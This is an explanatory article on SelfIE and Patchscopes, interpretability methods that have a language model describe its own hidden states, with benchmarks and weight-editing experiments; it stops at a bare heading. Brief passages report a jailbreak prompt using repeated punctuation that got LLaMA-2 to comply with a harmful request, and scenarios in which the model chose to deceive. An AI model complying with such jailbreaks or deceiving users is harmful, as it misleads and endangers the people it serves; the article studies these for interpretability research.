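# SelfIE: how a language model can describe its own hidden states in words

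## How SelfIE and Patchscopes turn a hidden state into words

SelfIE (Self-Interpretation of Embeddings) is a method for finding out what a large language model represents internally at a given point as it processes a text. A researcher copies one of the model's internal vectors into a second run of the same model, where the model describes the vector in ordinary English. Chen, Vondrick and Mao, three computer scientists at Columbia University, introduced the method in *SelfIE*, first released in March 2024. Two months earlier, a group at Google Research and Tel Aviv University had released Patchscopes, a more general scheme built on the same idea. Both papers appeared that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

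Asking a model why it gave an answer is easier than interpreting its internal vectors, but the reply need not match the computation that produced the answer. A model may even answer a question differently when it has to give reasons, and those reasons then can't explain the answer it gives without them. The internal vectors do produce the answer, but they are hard to interpret because they are long lists of numbers.

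### Layers, hidden states and the residual connection

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The largest version of GPT-2, a small model by later standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives each a vector of 1,600 numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2, 80 in the model that Chen and colleagues studied). A layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier token positions. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on each position separately. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position after one layer. With $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $h^{\ell}$ for all positions together,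 a layer computes

$$\hat h^{\ell} = \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}) + \hat h^{\ell}.$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The plus signs in the two formulas are the residual connections. Each part of a layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers so far have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). SelfIE relies heavily on the fact that information added by one layer stays in this sum unless a later layer cancels it.

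Researchers had ways of reading hidden states before 2024. The most common is the linear probe, a simple classifier. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states from many texts, labels each with the property of interest (such as whether a door in a story is open or closed), and trains the classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. Every new property needs new labels and a new probe, and a probe can only output answers that appear in its training data. For example, a probe for a country's largest city can't output a city that was missing from its training examples.

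The logit lens, introduced in *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), needs no labels. It applies the matrix that GPT-2 uses after its last layer to hidden states from earlier layers. This gives a probability for each vocabulary token, as if the model had stopped early. The guesses often make sense. In a text containing the word "autoregressive", GPT-2's middle layers favoured "oreceptor" after "aut", before later layers predicted the right ending. But the lens only ranks single tokens that could come next. A hidden state might encode that the user seems to be in distress, and no single next token would express that. In very early layers the guesses are sometimes nonsense, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the vectors contain.

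### The SelfIE procedure

Chen and colleagues observed that a chat model can repeat or summarize a passage in its prompt without any special training, so they put a hidden state where the passage would go. In their introductory example, the text under study is "Highest mountain on Earth elevation", and the model outputs 8,848.86.

1. Run the model on the text (the original pass) and store the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ from a chosen source layer $\ell$ and position $i$.
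2. Write an interpretation prompt, which contains a placeholder token and a request about it, for instance "[X] Please repeat the previous message".
3. Start a second run of the same model on this prompt (the interpretation pass). When the computation reaches the insertion layer $k$, throw away the hidden state at the placeholder's position $s$ and put the stored vector in its place.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and take the next token. Repeat the replacement for every further token until the description is complete.

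In the example the description comes out as "Everest", a word that appears in neither the input nor the output. The whole intervention fits in one line, where the bar marks hidden states of the interpretation pass:

$$\bar h_s^{k} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}$$

Below layer $k$, the model processes an ordinary placeholder. Above layer $k$, attention can move information from the placeholder's position to the end of the prompt, where the model generates its words. These layers also keep adding to the inserted vector, as they would to any other hidden state.

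Chen and colleagues mostly used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Their standard interpretation prompt puts the placeholder in the user's turn and begins the assistant's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" for the model to continue. They repeat the placeholder five times, overwrite all five copies with the same vector, and insert at $k = 3$. They do not explain the repetition, but later work on activation oracles, which are models fine-tuned to answer questions about inserted vectors, offers a plausible reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting the vector more strongly helped a little, and suggested that language models tend to spread weight across many tokens and rarely base a whole explanation on one. Inserting five copies of the vector would help counter that tendency.

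The request can be narrower than a summary. For a question about making a weapon, Chen and colleagues had the reply begin "Sure, the materials mentioned in the message are:", and for facts they used a version that names a category. Such prompts get more specific descriptions, but the materials prompt presupposes that the vector relates to materials, and a compliant model will tend to list some. Readers of SelfIE output therefore need to see the interpretation prompt next to the description.

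No step involves training, and a description can use any words in the language. Describing every hidden state takes a lot of computation, though, because a 20-token prompt in an 80-layer model yields 1,600 hidden states, and each description requires its own round of text generation.

### Why an early layer can read a late vector

With $k = 3$, a vector from layer 60 enters the model at layer 3, 57 layers before the layer that produced it. The layers just above layer 3 normally receive vectors that have passed through only three layers, so it is not obvious that they could process a vector from layer 60 in a meaningful way.

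Because of the residual connections, the model's output is the final matrix applied to a sum of contributions from all layers. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that this pushes the layers towards one shared way of representing information, so that a vector keeps its meaning when moved to a different depth. Nostalgebraist had made a related argument to explain why the logit lens works. It is easiest for a layer that adds a correction to its input to leave most of that input unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small corrections over a few big ones. Both tendencies keep the representation stable from layer to layer.

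Neither argument proves that the representation is shared. Nostalgebraist noted that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the logit lens would then show gibberish. Some real models come close to this. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and they described a "representational drift" in which layers encode the same feature differently. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer.

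More recent measurements suggest that the sharpest change comes at the first layer. Bauer and colleagues report that hidden states after that layer have very little similarity to the input token vectors, while similarity between one layer and the next stays fairly stable from then on. In their runs on Qwen3-8B, inserting vectors after the second layer worked better than replacing the token vector itself, though they ran no formal comparison. An insertion layer of 3 comes just after the sharp change. But small changes between neighbouring layers can add up, so hidden states at layer 3 and layer 60 may still not be similar. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a key limitation of the whole approach is that a vector inserted from elsewhere can push the model into internal states unlike any that occur in normal use, where its output may be unreliable.

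Chen and colleagues tested how the insertion layer $k$ affects accuracy. They used descriptions of scenes from a text-based game and had the model choose between two possible states of an object, averaging the results for each $k$ over source layers. Accuracy was generally higher for $k$ below 20, roughly the first quarter of the model's layers, and fell for later insertion. They suggest that a late insertion may leave too few layers to carry the information from the placeholder to the end of the prompt.

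*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) points to a further cause, which it calls placeholder contamination. The original placeholder token is still present in all the layers below the insertion point, and later positions can attend to it there. In one experiment, the researchers inserted vectors for the name "Paris Hilton" into a prompt asking for a description. Vectors from the first six layers gave a sensible progression from rigatoni through Hilton Hotels to the celebrity. Vectors from layer 7 onward, which they also inserted at layer 7 or later, produced phrases such as "x is a placeholder". The contamination gets worse as $k$ rises, because the placeholder remains in more layers, and it would produce the same decline that Chen and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues' ablation cannot separate the two explanations, but both favour early insertion.

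Early insertion also has a drawback, because at $k = 3$ nearly the entire model runs after the vector goes in, and those layers can add knowledge. A vector that encodes only "highest mountain on Earth" might come out as "Everest" because the interpretation pass worked out the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the method guarantees only that the rest of the computation can derive the description from the vector, not that the vector itself stores everything in it. The interpretation pass cannot take information directly from the original text, since it never sees that text.

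### The relevancy score

Language models tend to keep writing. Once a description has begun with "Mount Everest", the model may well add something true about Mount Everest that has nothing to do with the hidden state. Chen and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" and ask whether the vector encodes the whole sentence or just the name. Their relevancy score addresses this word by word. For the $j$-th token $t_j$ of a description, with interpretation prompt $I$ and preceding tokens $t_{<j}$, it is

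$$r_j = P(t_j \mid I,\, t_{<j},\, h_i^{\ell}) \;-\; P(t_j \mid I,\, t_{<j}).$$

The first term is the token's probability with the hidden state inserted. The second is its probability when the placeholder keeps its own hidden state and everything else, including the description so far, stays the same. A score near 1 means the token depends almost entirely on the insertion. A score near 0 means the model would have been about as likely to produce the token without the insertion, and a negative score means the insertion made the token less likely.

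The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works on the Everest sentence.

| Token | With the hidden state | Without it | Relevancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Everest | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| is | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| a | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| popular | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| tourist | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| attraction | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

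Judging by these numbers, the name comes from the vector and the remark about tourism comes from the model's tendency to finish sentences. In their figures, Chen and colleagues shade each word by its score so readers can discount the pale ones.

A word can score low even when the vector encodes what it describes. Suppose the description were "Eiffel Tower". After "Eiffel", almost any model will write "Tower" with or without the insertion, so "Tower" scores close to zero even if the vector encodes the monument. The score measures what the vector contributes beyond the preceding words, and some of what it encodes will be redundant with them. A word can also score high without describing anything in the vector. The comparison is with an ordinary placeholder, so any vector that disturbs the model enough to change its output can raise the probability of some word. Comparing against a different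 real hidden state would be a stricter test.

The more serious limit is that the score, which Chen and colleagues present as a treatment effect, measures a causal effect only in the interpretation pass. A high score for "Everest" shows that the inserted vector caused the word "Everest" to appear in the description. It does not show that the model used the idea of Everest to arrive at 8,848.86 in the original pass, because the hidden state could have contained that information without the model using it. To establish use, one has to change the hidden state in the original pass and see whether the answer changes.

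### Patchscopes as the general case

Ghandeharioun and colleagues set out to describe a whole family of such methods. A Patchscope begins, like SelfIE, with a hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ from a source text. The researcher then makes five choices: a target prompt $T$ (the interpretation prompt), a position $s$ in it, a mapping $f$ to apply to the vector beforehand, a model $M^*$ to act as the reader, and a layer $k$ of that model. The replacement becomes

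$$\bar h_s^{k} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}).$$

Several earlier techniques are special cases of this scheme. If $k$ is the reader's last layer, the reader only converts the inserted vector into token probabilities, so the target prompt has no effect on the result. With no mapping, this is exactly the logit lens, and adding a trained mapping gives the tuned lens. Setting $f$ to zero gives the experiments in which researchers delete information to see whether the model depended on it. Linear probes are not included, because they never return the vector to a language model.

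| Method | Target prompt | Mapping | Reader | Insertion layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | any, without effect | none | same model | last |
| Tuned lens | any, without effect | trained, one per source layer | same model | last |
| Entity description (Patchscopes) | three names with short descriptions, then "x" | none, or trained for a different reader | same model or a larger relative | same as the source layer |
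| SelfIE | placeholder and a request to summarize it | none | same model | 3 |

SelfIE is thus one setting of the five choices, except that it overwrites five positions at once, while the formal definition overwrites only one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mention inserting at several positions as a possible fix for placeholder contamination and leave it to future work. Their target prompts often give examples instead of instructions. To get a description of an entity, they list "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and two similar entries, then end with "x" and replace its hidden state.

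Choosing the settings still takes some judgment. In a later explainer, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with the same layer for source and insertion, moving the insertion to an earlier layer for open-ended descriptions, and putting the placeholder late in the prompt to limit contamination. They add that complicated prompts may require trying many configurations.

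Since 2024, the name SelfIE has also come to cover variants of the original method. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) write the untrained method as $f(h) = \alpha h$, inserted at layer 0 in place of the token vector. The number $\alpha$, which is absent from the original equation, sets the vector's length, and they note that its best value varies from vector to vector, often within a narrow range. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise uses SelfIE as its untrained baseline, but with a prompt that asks for the meaning of a word. Results for "SelfIE" in recent papers therefore often come from a close variant of the 2024 procedure that inserts the vector below the break that Bauer and colleagues observed.

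Patchscopes differs from SelfIE mainly in letting researchers change the reader and the mapping. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of the chat model Vicuna to describe hidden states from the 7-billion-parameter version, with a learned mapping between the two. A more fluent reader can give better descriptions, but it may also contain knowledge that the smaller model lacks. In SelfIE, any knowledge added during the interpretation pass at least comes from the model under study. The mapping became important in later work because it lets researchers add a small trained component, called an adapter, without changing the model itself.

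SelfIE includes the relevancy score, which has no counterpart in Patchscopes. Chen and colleagues also used the descriptions of hidden states to choose which layer's weights to edit and what result the edit should aim for.

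## Readouts checked against known answers

The simplest test of a readout is to choose hidden states whose contents researchers can work out in advance, generate descriptions of them, and count how often the descriptions match those contents. The score depends a good deal on what counts as a match and how many attempts the method gets.

### Open or closed: the TextWorld test

Chen and colleagues took their known answers from TextWorld, a program that generates small text-based games. They produced 12,900 samples, each with a game transcript, an object from the game (the entity) and two possible states of that object, only one of which is true when the transcript ends. In the sample they print, the player opens a trunk in a bedroom. The entity is the bedroom's wooden door, which is closed.

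In the original pass, the model read the transcript followed by the entity's name, and the researchers stored the hidden state at that last mention. In the interpretation pass, the model continued a sentence that offered "closed" and "open" in random order and then asked for the wooden door's current state. A reply counted as correct if it contained the true state. Because the interpretation prompt named the entity and both options, the model needed the hidden state only to choose between them.

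If doors in these games were nearly always closed, for instance, a model could do well on such a test by always answering "closed". Chen and colleagues therefore balanced the data so that a linear probe given only the entity or only the transcript could do no better than chance.

They kept 3,400 samples for evaluation and used the other 9,500 to train probes for comparison. Each probe compares the stored hidden state $h$ with two vectors, $c_+$ for the statement "the wooden door is closed" and $c_-$ for "the wooden door is open", which come from the model's last layer. Training adjusts a matrix $W$, and the probe chooses "closed" if

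$$c_+^{\top} W h > c_-^{\top} W h.$$

SelfIE picked the right state 60 to 80 percent of the time, with better results for later source layers. This was about as accurate as a probe trained on 100 samples. Chen and colleagues describe the result as recovering 60 to 80 percent of the information about the entity's state, which is too generous because guessing already gives 50 percent. If the model reads the state correctly in some cases and guesses in the rest, 60 percent accuracy means it reads the state in only a fifth of cases, and 80 percent means three fifths.

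A probe trained on 100 samples is also a modest baseline when 9,500 are available. Chen and colleagues trained one on the full set, but they show its accuracy only as a dashed line in a graph and claim only that SelfIE matches the 100-sample probe.

The test shows that an untrained readout can extract real information from a hidden state. It is weaker evidence for open-ended descriptions, the main attraction of SelfIE, because the model only had to choose between two words. The transcript also contains the answer, so the test can't show that SelfIE reveals anything beyond the input text. Later controlled tests added a comparison with the input text.

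Smaller models did worse, apparently because they often failed to follow the instruction. LLaMA-2-Chat named neither option in 27.17 percent of replies at 7 billion parameters, 17.68 percent at 13 billion and 3.84 percent at 70 billion. Those replies count as wrong, so the 7B model would score about 36 percent if it guessed at random in the rest. When Chen and colleagues removed these replies, all three sizes had similar accuracy. They conclude that smaller models can also recover the information but often fail to answer in the required form. However, removing the replies may overstate the smaller models' accuracy if the vectors behind those replies were also the hardest to read.

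### Attributes and names in Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a readout could produce an answer without a list of options. They used GPT-J, a 2021 open model with 6 billion parameters, and facts such as "the largest city in the United States is New York City". They kept only facts that GPT-J could complete by itself. For each fact, they took five Wikipedia passages that mention the subject and stored the hidden state at the subject's last token, "States" in this example. They inserted that hidden state in place of "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x".

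The comparison covered 12 kinds of fact and 1,453 data points. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of the 12 and significantly less accurate on one. A selection shows how much the results varied:

| Fact to extract | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
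| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Broader category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The scoring favoured the Patchscope. For each source layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every insertion layer and counted a hit if any of them produced the right answer within 20 tokens, while the probe had one guess. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that this procedure takes 480 runs per task for a 32-layer model, even with only the first 15 source layers. If each of 32 insertion layers had an independent 5 percent chance of producing the right word, at least one would succeed about 81 percent of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the inflation is smaller. It matters most where few answers are possible, as with solid, liquid and gas, and less for a chief executive's name, which a model is unlikely to produce by luck.

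The probe also scores low on chief executives because it can only output names from its training data, and half of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 data points. The result therefore supports the practical claim that a readout works where labels are scarce. It does not show that the hidden state of a company's name contains the name of its chief executive, because GPT-J may retrieve that name during the interpretation pass.

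Readouts from running text became less accurate at later source layers, whereas those from TextWorld became more accurate. The SelfIE paper suggests that late hidden states in running text have shifted towards predicting the next word, which makes information about the subject harder to read out.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the hidden state at the final token, "Wales", and inserted it at the same layer of a prompt for a short description. Layers 1 and 2 gave "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only "Wales". Layer 4 gave a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, and layer 5 gave the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. Layer 6 gave Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. The descriptions cover more of the phrase as attention brings in information from the earlier tokens.

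To test this beyond single examples, they compared the model's descriptions of 200 well-known and 200 obscure entities with short Wikipedia descriptions. The overlap in wording grew over the first five layers and then slowly declined. They tentatively attribute the decline to placeholder contamination. Obscure entities scored much lower. These results are good evidence that the readout tracks which name the model has assembled so far.

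### The length of the inserted vector

A vector has a direction and a length, and a readout can fail because the length is wrong. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Self-explaining SAE features*, when they applied SelfIE to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separately trained network that breaks hidden states into many directions, each usually standing for one concept. These features have no natural length, so the researcher has to choose one.

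They inserted feature vectors from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, into the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and generated explanations with the vectors scaled to 32 different lengths. Vectors that were too short gave explanations that contradicted one another, perhaps because the signal was too weak for the model to pick up. Vectors that were too long gave uninformative explanations, such as that "X" was a word or phrase with some specific meaning. The range in between was often narrow and differed from feature to feature. Explanations are still fluent outside that range, so a reader can't tell from the wording that they no longer reflect the vector.

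Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the length automatically by combining two signals: how closely a hidden state at the end of the prompt resembled the inserted feature, and how certain the model's prediction of its first word was. Keeping the three best-ranked explanations instead of all 32 raised agreement with existing labels only slightly, from about 51 to about 54 percent.

Those labels were unreliable, since GPT-3.5 had written them from a few texts in which the feature was active. The researchers therefore read 100 of the disagreements themselves. By a lenient standard, SelfIE alone was right in 33 cases and the existing label alone in 9. By a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. Much of the difference between the two standards came from features for a particular word, such as "compile", where SelfIE often described the meaning without producing the word.

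The original SelfIE copies each hidden state unchanged, so it does not have to choose a length for the vector. The copied length may still be unsuitable, because a vector from a late layer may be much longer or shorter than the vectors that layer 3 normally receives.

### What a small adapter changes

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attributes the unreliability of untrained readouts to a mismatch: nobody has fitted the vectors to the reader or taught the reader to extract what they encode. Pepper and colleagues measured how much of the problem goes away if one fits the vectors and leaves the model alone. Their simplest adapter is

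$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where $\alpha$ again sets the vector's length and $b$, the bias, is a vector added to every input. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. To train them, the researchers inserted $f(h)$ for vectors with known labels and adjusted $\alpha$ and $b$ to make each label more probable.

Learning $\alpha$ alone helped little. Adding $b$ accounted for about 85 percent of the improvement that Pepper and colleagues' best adapter made in predicting labels for new SAE features. Because $b$ is the same for every vector, it can't contain information about any one of them, and it mainly steers the model towards the right kind of description. When they trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, all its descriptions were in capitals when the inserted vector was short and almost none were when it was long, but the subject matter still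 depended on the vector. Much of the weakness of untrained SelfIE therefore comes from how the interpretation pass elicits a description, so a poor untrained description is weak evidence that a hidden state lacks the information.

The bias can also lead an adapter to produce a specific description when it has received no information. Given a zero vector in place of a hidden state, an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

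For the topic test, Pepper and colleagues ran prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics and subtracted the average hidden state from each topic's hidden state. They used the description of each held-out vector as a search query. The right topic came first 1.3 percent of the time with untrained SelfIE, 79.4 percent with the trained adapter $\alpha h + b$, and 93.7 percent with a larger trained adapter that multiplies $h$ by a full matrix. All three figures count the best of six descriptions, generated at different lengths. With one fixed length, the larger adapter scored 82.9 percent and untrained SelfIE 0.04 percent.

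The search checks only the topic of a description. In an example on the project's web page, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) compare a description produced without training, "a small bay or inlet of the sea", with one produced after training, "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". Chuuk Lagoon, in Micronesia, is a far more precise answer, but the battle usually called the largest in naval history is Leyte Gulf, in the Philippines.

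SAE features allow a stricter test, because a researcher can compare a label with what the feature does. Pepper and colleagues had the model write short conversations that fit a label and measured how often the feature became active in them. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, labels from untrained SelfIE succeeded 48.1 percent of the time and labels from the best adapter 69.7 percent. The existing labels used to train the adapter succeeded 50.0 percent of the time, so untrained SelfIE nearly matched them on these vectors, although it had failed almost completely on topics.

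One feature of the smaller Llama model responds to event listeners, pieces of code that run when something happens, such as a mouse click. Its existing label was so vague that 51 features shared it.

| Source of label | Length setting | Label, shortened | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing label | – | Assistant should complete a code snippet | 2% |
| Untrained SelfIE | 1 | Small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
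| Untrained SelfIE | 2 | Device that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| Untrained SelfIE | 3 | Formal meeting or gathering | 3% |
| Trained adapter | 1 | Event listener and callback definitions | 100% |
| Trained adapter | 2 | Code that defines a new event handler | 98% |
| Trained adapter | 3 | Code that defines the event handling function | 100% |

Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect. Among the same 4,541 held-out features, they found 30 where every version of the existing label failed completely and a SelfIE label succeeded every time.

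In the Qwen-2.5 family, descriptions produced with a trained adapter put the right topic among the first 100 search results 74 percent of the time at 7 billion parameters and 85 percent at 72 billion. Untrained SelfIE stayed below 2 percent at every size, so a larger model did not by itself make up for the mismatch.

### Finding "Plato" between question and answer

Topics and SAE features are unusually clean vectors. For a case closer to ordinary use, Pepper and colleagues tested two-hop questions, which require an intermediate fact. For example, Llama 3.1 completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens". The intermediate fact is that the author is Plato, whose name appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly without written reasoning and whose intermediate person or thing it could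 name when asked. From 5,546 such questions, they drew 500 and generated ten descriptions for every layer and token position.

Untrained SelfIE produced the intermediate name at least once in 56.4 percent of the 500 prompts, and the trained adapter, again $\alpha h + b$, did so in 91.0 percent. Both rates are based on roughly 6,400 descriptions per prompt. Among prompts where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in only 0.38 percent of untrained descriptions and 4.26 percent of trained ones. Many of the positions, such as those before the word "Republic", could not have encoded the name, so these low percentages are not error rates. They still matter to anyone who doesn't already know the answer, because even with the adapter, "Plato" would appear in about 270 of 6,400 descriptions, and nothing would mark those as the important ones.

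The model could also supply "Plato" from its own knowledge during the interpretation pass. Given a vector that encodes only "The Republic", it could write "a dialogue by Plato", and that would count as a hit. The relevancy score would not reveal this, because inserting the book raises the probability of "Plato" too. The risk is real for such a well-known pair. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Gong and colleagues in which familiar associations overrode the contextual information in an inserted vector.

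The web page includes a token-by-token breakdown of a similar question about the birthplace of the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. With the adapter, nine out of ten descriptions named Pablo Neruda at layers 6 and 7 on the last token of "Poems", before the model had read the rest of the title. The model may have recognized the book that early, or the interpretation pass may have supplied the poet from the partial title. At the final position, where the model starts its answer, Neruda first appeared at layer 19 and was in all ten descriptions at layer 23. This is consistent with the model retrieving the author before answering "Chile", but attention could also have carried the title to the final position.

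Pepper and colleagues' comparison with linear probes gives some evidence that the hidden states encode the name itself. The probes mapped hidden states to a fixed set of entities and found the intermediate one in 85.6 percent of prompts. A linear probe can't run the many layers of computation that an interpretation pass uses to recall an author. But the probes relied on text embeddings, vectors that place related texts close together, and "The Republic" may be close enough to "Plato" to produce a match. The two-hop test therefore shows that the name can be recovered from the hidden states, but not whether the model had already retrieved it when it answered "Athens".

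## Reading the model's reasoning and editing its behavior

Researchers want a method like SelfIE mainly to read hidden states whose contents they don't already know. Chen and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-2-70B-Chat while the model answered questions about ethics, physics and an invented person, and responded to harmful requests. They then used SelfIE's descriptions to decide how to change the model's weights, and the changes altered its answers.

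### Readings of single answers

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one person instead. When Chen and colleagues asked the model for a one-word answer on whether it would pull the lever, it answered "Yes". When they also asked for a reason, it answered that it would not, because that would be an active decision to divert the trolley. In the one-word version, the model described the hidden state at the question mark in layer 75 as "A lot of people would answer 'yes' to this question without hesitation". Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have been conforming to majority opinion.

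The figure includes two more readings of the same prompt, which suggest a different reason for the model's answer. Both come from layer 76, at neighbouring tokens in the marker that closes the user's message. One is "the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few", and the other is about sacrificing one person to save others. A model that only counted lives would also answer "Yes". The remark about what most people would say could come from the model's knowledge of this famous problem, added during the interpretation pass.

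For two other questions, Chen and colleagues trace a sequence of ideas through the layers. One was whether swimming through syrup would be harder than through water, and the model answered "Harder". The other was about the research interests of Donald McQueen at Columbia, a person they invented by combining the names Donald Duck and Lightning McQueen. The model replied that he was a professor of psychiatry who studied neural circuits.

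| Question | Layer | Token | Description, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrup | 20 | "through" | Swimming through a glittery liquid |
| Syrup | 30 | "rup", from "syrup" | Swimming through a liquid thicker than water |
| Syrup | 65 | end of the prompt | Viscosity measures a fluid's resistance to flow |
| McQueen | 30 | "Mc" | Finding a McDonald's in Scotland |
| McQueen | 45 | "en", from "McQueen" | A great-grandfather, John McLean, born in Inverness |
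| McQueen | 50 | "en" | Dr. McLean's research on psychedelics for PTSD |
| McQueen | 65 | "en" | Dr. McQueen's research on cannabis for cancer |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model identified thickness as the relevant property of syrup and then retrieved the concept of viscosity. But the three readings come from successively later tokens, so the progression may reflect how much of the question the model had read rather than how deeply it had processed it. The interpretation pass could also have turned "thicker than water" into a textbook definition of viscosity.

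The McQueen readings are easier to compare because three of the four come from the same token. According to Chen and colleagues, the model linked "Mc" to Scotland and Scotland to the similar name McLean, identified McLean as a doctor, and transferred the profession to McQueen. The name "McLean" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so this is a good example of what an open-ended readout can turn up. But other explanations fit the readings equally well. McLean is also the name of a well-known psychiatric hospital near Boston, so the model could have linked the name to psychiatry without associating it with a Scottish doctor. The last reading is about cancer, which the model's answer never mentions.

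Chen and colleagues also examined an adversarial prompt, which added text, including repeated punctuation, to a harmful request to get past the model's safety training. At layer 45, SelfIE described a sense of urgency, and at layer 79 it described a user who wanted immediate help in a crisis. Another description at layer 79 was a request that the user stop writing in capital letters because it looks like shouting. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model inferred a crisis from the punctuation and complied to avoid the user's aggression. However, the prompt was not in capitals, and other parts of the added text could also have caused the model to comply. They do not report testing whether the attack still works without the punctuation.

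Even among the published examples, some descriptions don't fit. In a scenario about office politics, a coworker asks a pointed question about a new project, but a final-layer description mentions name-calling, which never occurs.

### What selected examples can show

The one-word trolley prompt has about 70 tokens, which gives more than 5,600 hidden states across 80 layers, and the figure shows descriptions of three of them. Readers can't tell from these how many of the other descriptions were irrelevant or contradictory. For the McQueen and office examples, Chen and colleagues put descriptions of all hidden states on their project page, so readers can check the selection. Readers still can't check whether a description is right, because nobody knows what the model was representing.

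The examples show that SelfIE can produce specific descriptions containing ideas that are absent from the prompt. These descriptions are also useful as hypotheses. For example, researchers can test the claim "The model said yes because most people would" by changing the relevant hidden state in the original pass. Without such tests, the readings don't show how often SelfIE is wrong or whether the model used the idea to reach its answer, even when the relevancy scores are high.

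In an appendix, Chen and colleagues study deception more systematically. They collected descriptions from 100 scenarios in which the model chose to deceive, and defined seven categories. For each category, they took the 100 descriptions closest to it in meaning and plotted which layers these came from. They see a progression of reasoning from lower to higher layers. But this method assigns 100 descriptions to every category, even if they fit it poorly, and they report no comparison with scenarios in which the model was honest.

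### Supervised Control

Chen and colleagues' first editing method, Supervised Control, trains one layer to produce a vector with a chosen description. In one example, they used it to make the model treat a Molotov cocktail as a drink.

1. Run the model on a prompt about Molotov cocktails and choose a hidden state to change. They chose one at layer 3.
2. Run it on a text that expresses the wanted idea, describe the hidden states, and pick a vector $v$ whose description matches. They used the word "drink" in "a type of drink", at layer 70, which SelfIE described as a user asking for a drink.
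3. Adjust the weights of layer 3 until it outputs something close to $v$ for the original prompt. All other layers stay fixed.

Let $F_\theta^{\ell}$ stand for everything that layer $\ell$ does, including its residual connections, with weights $\theta$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \big\lVert v - F_\theta^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1})_i \big\rVert^2 + 100\cdot \mathrm{MSE}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(g),\, F_{\theta_0}^{\ell}(g)\big).$$

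The first term is the squared distance between the target and the layer's current output at position $i$. The second term limits changes to the model's other behavior. It grows as the edited layer's outputs on ordinary text move further from the original layer's. Here $g$ stands for hidden states from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, $\theta_0$ for the weights before the edit, and MSE for mean squared error. This formula follows Chen and colleagues' main text. The version in their appendix compares the layer's output with its input, probably by mistake.

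Because the loss depends only on one layer's output, training does not need to compute gradients through the rest of the model. The drink edit took eight updates of ten seconds each. Afterwards the model defined a Molotov cocktail as a mix of vodka, triple sec and citrus juice. When Chen and colleagues asked why a Molotov cocktail had put someone in hospital, it suggested alcohol poisoning. The new meaning carried over to questions the training had not included. The edit may have been easy, since "cocktail" already means a drink and the layer only had to lose the effect of "Molotov".

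#### Editing facts

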